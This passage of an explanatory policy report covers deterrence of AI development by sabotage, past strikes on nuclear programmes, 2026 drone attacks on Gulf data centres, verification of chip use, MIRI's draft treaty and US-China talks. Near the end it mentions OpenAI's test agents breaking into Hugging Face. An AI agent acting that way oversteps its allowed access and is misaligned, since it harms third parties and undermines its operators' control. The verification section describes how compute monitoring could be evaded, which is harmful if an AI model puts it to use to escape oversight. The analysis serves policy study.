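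Russia is an awkward case because it has nuclear weapons but a weak AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that such a state might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Other states could not deter it by threatening to sabotage its AI development, because it has so little to sabotage.

Criminal groups are even less like the targets that MAIM requires. A gang that runs stolen or downloaded weights on rented machines has no long training run to interrupt. Suppose the police have a 1% chance of stopping the gang in time, success is worth 10 to it, and S is zero. The loss from being stopped, L, would then have to be 990 to deter the gang. No value of L would deter a group whose members accept their own deaths.

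A threat might influence those who make a large criminal project possible. A state that sheltered a gang with thousands of chips would have territory and power stations to lose, as Syria did when Turkey threatened it in 1998. To counter terrorists, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose nonproliferation of advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models, rather than relying on MAIM.

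## What strikes and sabotage have achieved against weapons programmes

States have attacked each other's nuclear projects since the Second World War, when Norwegian commandos blew up equipment that was making heavy water for Germany. Nobody has yet sabotaged a rival's AI project in the way MAIM threatens, so those attacks are the closest available evidence of what sabotage could achieve against AI.

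### Four attacks on nuclear programmes

| Attack | Aim | Damage | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Keep Iraq from making plutonium | Reactor destroyed | Disputed | Began a larger, secret programme |
| Israel on Syria's reactor, 2007 | Keep Syria from making plutonium | Reactor destroyed | Apparently permanent | Buried the remains and denied everything |
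| Stuxnet computer worm on Iran, about 2009–10 | Slow uranium enrichment | About 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges | Almost none to two years | Replaced the machines and kept enriching |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | End uranium enrichment | Severe at three main sites | A few months to two years | Suspended cooperation with inspectors |

In 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that it believed Iraq would soon use to make plutonium for bombs. That would have been difficult, because French technicians worked there, international inspectors visited, and the reactor's design was poorly suited to it. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq had no real weapons programme at the time, only scientists exploring the option with uneven political support. After the attack, Saddam Hussein gave them money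 and a clear goal. According to one often repeated count, the nuclear staff grew from about 400 to 7,000.

Braut-Hegghammer calls the results of the 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor mixed. The raid prompted Iraq to start a weapons programme, but it also pushed the country from plutonium to enriching uranium, which was slower and harder. The new programme was badly run, yet by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq might have reached that point sooner with a working reactor, and nobody can rule that out. Bombing did not end the programme in 1991 either. American planners started the Gulf War with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than 20.

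An attack delays a programme only if the damage outweighs the extra effort it provokes. Suppose that W years of work remain, that the damage adds D years, and that the owner then works g times as fast. The attack gains time if

(W + D) ÷ g > W

If an attack does three years of damage to a programme with ten years of work left, a 30% increase in effort cancels the delay. With two years left, the programme would have to move two and a half times as fast to cancel it. Early attacks on half-hearted programmes are therefore the most likely to backfire, and the attack on Osirak seems to have been one of these.

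The attack on Syria's reactor is the clearest success. Israel had photographs from inside the building, so it knew what it was attacking, and the project depended on that one reactor and on help from North Korea. Israel didn't admit the attack until 2018, which let the Syrian government pretend that nothing important had happened and avoid retaliating. Syria is not known to have tried again, though the attack can't be the only reason, because the civil war that began in 2011 would have made another attempt very difficult. Israeli officials point out that the Islamic State group later controlled the area where the reactor had stood.

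The Stuxnet worm is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, though neither has formally admitted it. American officials told The New York Times that such sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka (2013) disagrees in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, using inspectors' records to argue that Iran's enrichment capacity kept growing and that discovering the worm may have helped Iran to fix weaknesses. Both estimates depend on a guess about how many centrifuges Iran would have installed without Stuxnet, which the records can't show.

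### Iran since 2025

In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel claimed to have evidence of recent work towards one, and attacked on 13 June. The United States joined on 22 June, striking the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months. The CIA's director said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in July the Pentagon settled on one to two years. These estimates partly measure different things. A country could start enriching again at a small site within months and still lack the plant it needs to turn uranium into metal for a bomb.

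None of these estimates shows what happened to the uranium. Inspectors believed that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60% just before the attack, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The strikes damaged the factories that produced it, but they also left inspectors unable to verify where it was.

Whatever the strikes of June 2025 achieved, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again within nine months, on 28 February 2026, with the nuclear programme among their stated reasons. By then inspectors had not seen the stockpile for more than eight months. There appears to be no agreed public estimate of how much further the second campaign delayed the programme.

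### Why the record may look better than it is

In *Attacking the Atom*, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann (2011) compare attacks on nuclear facilities from the Second World War to the Syrian case. They find that some attacks delayed the target's programme, but only in limited circumstances that might not recur. Their findings are more favourable to force than Braut-Hegghammer's, but the two studies are compatible, because destroying a reactor can block one route to a bomb while making a government more determined to find another.

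Both studies can only use attacks that happened, and governments tend to attack where they expect success. Suppose an attack would have an 80% chance of success against five of 20 nuclear programmes and a 10% chance against the other 15. If governments attack only the five easy targets, the historical success rate will be about 80%, but an attack on a programme picked at random would have only a 27.5% chance of success.

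How selectively governments choose their targets is less clear. In an earlier statistical study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states considered or made attacks mainly when they felt highly threatened, for instance by an autocratic government they had recently fought. The expected drawbacks of a raid explained little about their decisions, which suggests that a frightened government may not weigh them carefully.

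Still, states have not attacked the most dangerous targets. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, but neither country went ahead. No state has launched a preventive attack on the nuclear programme of a country that already had nuclear weapons, so there is no precedent that resembles an American attack on China or a Chinese attack on the United States.

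### What bombs can and cannot destroy in an AI project

A large data centre, like the Osirak reactor, is expensive, fixed in place and hard to hide. A trained model is easier to hide, like Iran's missing uranium. The weights of even a very large model such as Kimi K3 fit on a few portable drives, and a developer can keep copies in several cities. Researchers also remember what worked. Iraq kept most of its scientists after 1981, and Iran continued its nuclear programme after years of assassinations.

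Computing power would also return faster than centrifuges did, as long as suppliers kept delivering chips. Suppose a country's capacity is on course to grow by a factor of g each year, and an attack destroys a fraction f of what exists today. The country is back to its old capacity after

years = log(1 + f) ÷ log(g)

If a country's computing capacity grew roughly fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has recently, it would recover from losing half its chips in three to four months and from losing 90% in five to six. If capacity only doubled each year, recovery would take seven and 11 months respectively. Actual recovery would probably be slower, because a war would be likely to interrupt deliveries and frighten investors and insurers. Still, these estimates suggest that one attack on existing data centres would cause months of delay, and that a delay of years would require a long campaign.

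The victim's government could also give the country's remaining chips to a single developer. If the five largest American chip owners had lost half their computing power at the end of 2025, a developer given the other half would have had about four times as much as OpenAI. As in Iraq, the attack would have turned a scattered effort into a concentrated national one. The government would have to take the chips from their other users, including banks and hospitals, but a country under attack might accept that.

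### The data centres hit in the Gulf

The first evidence from real attacks on data centres comes from the 2026 war with Iran. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 1 March. AWS confirmed structural damage and power loss, and said its fire suppression systems had caused further water damage. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* calls the drone strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

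Two of the sites were in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain, but accounts of the damage in Bahrain differ. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. According to AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf Arab states, a drone struck nearby. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage to debris from a drone that had been shot down. If AGSI or Help Net Security is right, Iran may have claimed accidental damage as a successful strike.

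The effects on civilians were immediate. Banking apps stopped working across the UAE, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026). The same AWS facilities served both ordinary businesses and American government work. Some Gulf governments could not move their data to safety because their laws required sensitive public records to stay in the country (Responsible Statecraft).

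AWS does not appear to have published repair times. The newsletter Memorandum reports that the company waived all March charges in the region, which suggests weeks of disruption. AGSI describes a prolonged recovery in Bahrain, where another strike damaged Amazon's operation in April.

On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards warned that 18 American companies in the Gulf were now "legitimate targets", according to Faye Simanjuntak of the Asia Society. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre project, but did not attack it. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations told Axios (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026) that Iran wanted to show how damaging a direct conflict with it would be. Attacks with that aim are punishment rather than prevention. Nobody has suggested that Iran was trying to interrupt the training of a dangerous model, so the attacks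 are weak evidence about whether force could stop such training.

The strikes do show that a much weaker state can damage such buildings cheaply. Brookings notes that reinforced construction and air defences are expensive and may not hold off repeated waves of cheap drones. The wider effect is less clear. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that Iran meant to create hesitation about the UAE's AI plans and failed. But Soliman wrote less than three months after the first strikes, and investors may take longer to change their minds.

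### When an attack over AI becomes likelier

The closest study of whether states would go to war over AI is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios. They judge the probability of a preventive war to be low in absolute terms, but higher when a state wants to preserve its monopoly on AGI than when it wants to stop a rival from getting AGI first.

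This is the reverse of what MAIM's supporters have in mind, in which the country that is behind attacks the leader. One reason to think the leader might attack instead is that a country with AGI might be better able to attack and to defend itself afterwards. It would also know that AGI is possible, whereas a country that is behind would be attacking over a technology that might never work. The nuclear precedent is reassuring, because the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it.

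The newsletter Import AI concludes from RAND's study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* that the risk of attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about powerful AI. Experts who convince a government that AGI would transform the balance of power may therefore make a war more likely. Keeping leaders ignorant, which the newsletter doesn't recommend, is also dangerous, because a leader who learns of a rival's progress late has less time to find a response other than attack.

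In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), former White House official Jacob Stokes considers the case in which China gets ahead. CNAS recommends that the US government hold a scenario exercise on intervening to stop China from reaching AGI first, and prepare to reverse-engineer or steal a Chinese AGI. Officials would examine military strikes as one option, along with diplomacy, espionage and cyberattacks, and Stokes acknowledges that bombing could lead to general war. Press coverage concentrated on bombing. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) presents the report as a call to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres, which goes further than what CNAS recommends.

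The headlines therefore exaggerate an existing idea. An exercise is cheap, and it might persuade officials that strikes would achieve too little. But Chinese officials can read the report too, and they may conclude from it that the United States would attack a successful Chinese project whatever its purpose. Theft would be less dangerous than bombing because the rival would keep what it built. But theft would help only if the United States could run the stolen model safely, and it would not slow the race.

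Wilkins reports that Stokes thinks sabotage by cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stuxnet gives this view some support, because Iran did not respond with open military force, although American officials blamed it for later cyberattacks on American banks. But Iran was much weaker than the countries it suspected, and China would have less reason to hold back.

### Law and retaliation

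The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. Training a model is neither an armed attack nor an imminent one, even if the model might later be used in a war. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid on Osirak as a clear violation of the Charter. In 2025 the United States justified its strikes on Iran as collective self-defence with Israel, but that argument depended on an existing armed conflict and would not cover a sudden attack on a Chinese data centre in peacetime.

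Data centres shared by military and civilian users raise a separate problem once a war has begun. The laws of war let an attacker hit a site that makes an effective contribution to military action, unless the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. As Defense.info points out, commercial work becomes exposed when it shares a data centre with military work. The attacker still has to count the harm to a hospital whose records are stored in the same building, but may not know they are there. Separating military from civilian computing would protect civilians, but it would also show an enemy which buildings matter most.

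The most serious objection to attacking China is that it could retaliate. Iraq and Syria did not strike back, and in June 2025 Iran responded to the American raid by firing missiles at a US base in Qatar, an attack it had signalled in advance. In 2026 Iran fired on American bases and allies across the Gulf. China has hundreds of nuclear warheads. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, said that striking Chinese data centres over how China might use them in future would be the height of recklessness.

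Rendall and colleagues describe how such a conflict could grow. AI can't be counted like missiles, so each side might think it was likely to win. Secret cyberattacks could add to the confusion, because a government might enter a crisis without knowing its systems had been compromised. Some analysts also fear that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles. Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, but a government that was unsure might treat an attack on its data centres as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

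The United States would also have more to lose than its opponent in an exchange of attacks limited to data centres, because its companies own most of the world's AI chips. Experts told Axios that American data centres could be vulnerable to physical strikes or cyberattacks, and that the Pentagon and other security agencies have little spare capacity to replace what they might lose in a war.

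## Agreements between states that can be checked

The United States and China could avoid many of the dangers of sabotage if each limited its AI projects and let the other check. Spies can photograph a data centre and measure its heat, but with the owner's consent, inspectors can go inside, count the chips and test the owner's claims about what is running on them. Specialists call this verification. A country may have many reasons to keep foreigners out of its data centres, but once it has agreed to admit inspectors, turning them away is a breach of the agreement.

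Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, each country would declare where its large groups of AI chips are and what it uses them for. Inspectors would then check that the reported work took place as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did no other work, and that no large groups of chips are missing from the list. A country that wants to cheat has to defeat only one of these checks, and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 95% of false reports but only 30% of hidden data centres, the country will build a hidden data centre, and inspectors will have only a 30% chance of catching it.

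### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, or layers, each of which could in principle do all four jobs.

| Layer | What it checks | How ready it was in 2025 | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of what each chip computed | Limited versions exist, probably hackable | Flaws or back doors in the chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Needs new devices and, for the best versions, redesigned hardware | Encrypted traffic, or links the taps can't reach |
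| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Fits existing chips, but some methods remain unsolved | Small violations within the margin of error, or faked results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know | Could start soon | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Could start soon | People who lie well |
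| National intelligence | Anything that spies can learn | Already in use | Good counterintelligence |

In the first layer, a chip runs only approved system software, which records the chip's work and signs the record with a secret key. Confidential computing could also let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related security technologies in 2024. Such flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

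The sensors in the third layer avoid this problem because they are separate devices that both countries can examine. Inspectors would also re-run randomly chosen pieces of the declared training on computers they trust to see whether they get roughly the same result. Baker and colleagues give no dates for any of this. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a related family of devices, might still need "several years" of development.

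The verification layers that rely on people need no new technology, and frontier projects have employed many people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If AI systems do more of the research, fewer people will be able to reveal a violation.

If the six layers were independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. But one small, loyal team could defeat all three layers that rely on people, and one well-hidden cluster might escape all three technical ones. If the layers in each group succeeded or failed together, the six would amount to two independent layers, and the chance would fall to 75%.

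### Following a cap on training runs

Suppose two countries ban training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. As before, assume an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. The other numbers in this example are illustrative.

One country declares AI chips equivalent to two million H100s at 40 sites and describes the work done at each. Its developers submit the code, data and expected size of every large training run, preferably through secure hardware that lets inspectors run tests but not copy anything.

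*Chip count.* Inspectors compare the declaration with manufacturers' and customs records, then look for a random sample of serial numbers. The count has to be extremely accurate. The computing needed to reach the cap is

10²⁵ ÷ (400 trillion × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 290,000 chip-days

so about 800 hidden chips could break the cap in a year. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for 99.96% of the two million. If they couldn't find 1% of the chips, a cluster of the missing 20,000 could reach the cap in two weeks. It would draw about 20 MW, though, so satellites would have a fair chance of spotting it unless the owner disguised the site.

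Suppose the operator of a declared site with 100,000 chips reports that it only runs an existing chatbot. The site has three million chip-days of capacity a month. If the sensors are accurate to within 5%, the operator could divert 150,000 chip-days a month without being detected, enough for a forbidden training run over two months. Inspectors would therefore also want records from the chips or the network.

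*Suspicion.* One month the site uses 8% more power than its declared work should need. The operator may be cheating or have inefficient software. If inspectors check 40 sites every month and each check of an honest site has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, they will get about five false alarms a year. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a request for an explanation. Inspectors could then open a focused investigation, use more intrusive checks at that site, demand a temporary pause or impose a partial penalty. If the host government reported the anomaly first, the company probably acted alone, but the government's silence would suggest that it was involved.

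When inspectors establish a violation, governments have to decide how to respond. They could impose sanctions, cut off chip supplies, stop sharing the benefits of AI or, at the extreme, attack the project. Nuclear inspectors refer serious cases to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any punishment. If one of those two countries violated an agreement between them, the most dependable penalty would be that the other stopped complying too. This threat deters a government only if it prefers mutual restraint to a race.

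### The draft agreement from MIRI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a much stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would plausibly lead to human extinction. Their draft treaty would stop progress towards it until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades.

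| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from specific exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned, apart from specific exceptions |

DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the main limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same computing power.

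Governments would also have to find the world's AI chips and gather them in monitored buildings. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside these buildings. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is slow enough to make cheating on the main limit impractical. But they would reach 10²³ in six months, so the owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could secretly give an existing model the maximum further training the treaty permits.

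The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or help people get around the checks, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits. Scher and colleagues expect such improvements to cut the computing power needed threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could match one of 10²⁴ today after a little over four years. They also cite an estimate that the transformer design behind modern language models alone cut the computing power needed about sevenfold. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the banned research, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Self-driving cars, medical tools and other narrow uses would be exempt.

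An executive council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and either could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. Countries that stayed out could not own AI chips capable of contributing to superintelligence. Members would first use diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans against violators, and could go as far as disrupting a project.

### The case against it

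The agreement would intrude on far more than the frontier companies. A university department with three ordinary eight-chip servers has 24 H100s, so it would have to move them to a monitored site. Governments would also have to track what thousands of scientists were working on. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think that a limit on computing power would soon fail without such restrictions.

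An agreement might still fail if researchers found a different approach to AI that needs few chips. Baker and colleagues think that holding back a particular capability indefinitely is probably not viable. They would use verification to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before those systems spread. MIRI's researchers reply that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may favour the attacker too strongly for any defence to work. If controls cannot last and defences against such technologies do not work, an agreement would only postpone the disaster.

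Inspectors would also learn valuable secrets. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have access to the code and data of each other's larger training runs. They could not take storage devices home, but they could remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues propose running the tests instead on isolated computers that both sides guard and that report little more than "pass" or "fail". A thousand pass-or-fail answers can reveal at most 1,000 bits of information, while the weights of Kimi K3 contain about 22 trillion. Even a short message can give away a good idea, so the model's owner would also need some control over what the tests could check.

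Another objection is that enforcement would itself concentrate power. Two governments would have a veto over large training runs everywhere else, and a government could use the records that locate AI researchers to help silence them. MIRI answers that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave supreme power with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". This argument is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Narayanan and Kapoor do not, and would see the agreement as creating a real concentration of power to prevent a speculative one. The danger increases if chips cannot run without approval, since whoever grants the approval could shut down another country's AI services. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before any such shutdown.

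The draft also leaves little time to respond if a major power withdraws. A country with a million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days if it could use them all on one run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Destroying the chips and the factories might extend the delay to a decade or more, but it would also deprive people of the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues hope that strong verification and a clear will to enforce the agreement would be enough. That may be true for a small state, but it is hard to see how anyone could enforce the agreement against China or the United States within three days.

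### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked countries' nuclear declarations since the 1960s. Its inspectors work partly as accountants. For each plant they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

No measurement is perfect, so the amount of material inspectors measure rarely matches the recorded amount exactly. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, they could overlook the loss of 80 kilograms. The IAEA counts eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors of AI development would have the same problem if their measurements of chip use were off by 5%.

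Before 1991, inspectors mostly visited places where a country had declared nuclear material, and Iraq hid its weapons work elsewhere. The IAEA's governing board responded in 1992 by reaffirming that inspectors could demand to see undeclared sites. Inspectors began to use satellite images and intelligence from member states, and to wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary. Countries that accept it also report uranium mines, centrifuge factories and some research, and admit inspectors to more places at short notice, often 24 hours.

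Inspectors soon used the new methods to catch North Korea. In 1992, samples from the country showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites, and the IAEA reported it to the Security Council in 1993. Detection had worked, but the response did not stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006.

The IAEA did not find Syria's reactor before Israel bombed it. It also missed Libya's secret centrifuge programme and Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States, and an exile group exposed Natanz in 2002. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than American officials feared in the 1960s, though alliances and the cost of a bomb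 also held the number down.

AI inspectors could copy nuclear inspectors' use of broad declarations and short-notice visits, but they would have no equivalent of the cloths used to collect particles of enriched uranium. Those particles remain for years, whereas a training run may leave no trace once its owner has deleted the files. AI inspectors would therefore need chips or sensors that keep a record during training.

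### Making restraint safe

Deterrence needs reassurance as well as threats, because even perfect inspections would not persuade a government to hold back if it expected its rival to crush it afterwards.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest model a rival, such as China, that doesn't know whether the United States is restrained or aggressive. Their basic model assumes that the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage through AI. If that is uncertain, the rival will refrain from a preventive attack when

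w × (1 − t) × V < c

Here w is the chance that the United States gains the advantage, t is the rival's confidence that the United States would not abuse it, V is the harm to the rival of being dominated, and c is the rival's loss from attacking now. If V is 100, c is 40 and the United States is certain to gain the advantage, the rival needs to be more than 60% confident of American restraint to refrain from attacking. If the United States has only a 50% chance of gaining the advantage, 20% confidence is enough.

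An ordinary promise gives little reassurance, because an aggressive government would make it too. Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't help much either, because an aggressive government gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, so it would spend the same amount and wait. A government can give more reassurance by arranging to lose something only if it breaks its word. For instance, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. It could use them over the internet in normal times but would lose them if it attacked.

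The loss of the chips would have to outweigh the gain from domination, but a country that dominated the world might not miss them, or might take them back by force. Leaders also change, so a rival has to trust future presidents as well as the current one. The strongest guarantee would be AI systems that could not help with such an attack even if their owners told them to. Nobody can yet build these systems reliably, and the rival would still need inspections to check that no unrestricted systems existed.

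Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several weaker measures. American AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, including a secret one. Regular diplomacy would show whether a rival believed these assurances. A mutual limit on AI that both sides could verify would also offer reassurance, because it would keep either side from gaining an overwhelming advantage.

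### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

The United States and China are far from inspections. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and China calls it "AI". Both governments said the next exchange would take place by the end of November.

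Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met in November, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Neither government appears to have published an account of a formal session since then.

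Trump and Xi did reach one understanding in China, according to Bessent, who told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. In 2024, President Biden and Xi publicly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding Bessent described would cover much more, but without a text, it is unclear what would violate it.

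The incident channel could be useful sooner. If an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington could tell Beijing it was an accident before Beijing retaliated. A phone call would prove little by itself, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. An offer to share the agents' records would be more convincing.

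The United States does not appear to have said publicly what it wants from China on criminal or terrorist use of AI. The Straits Times suggests the two countries might work together to keep powerful models from people who would attack infrastructure or design biological weapons. Both would benefit, but they would have to agree on which models are too dangerous to release, and Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models.

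Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for slower AI development and international cooperation, while also asking for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Chinese authorities called this "fearmongering" and accused American laboratories of "malicious competition". They also worry that Anthropic's Mythos model could be used as a cyberweapon against China. Trump dismissed Amodei's warnings about human extinction as "a hoax". At the November summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.
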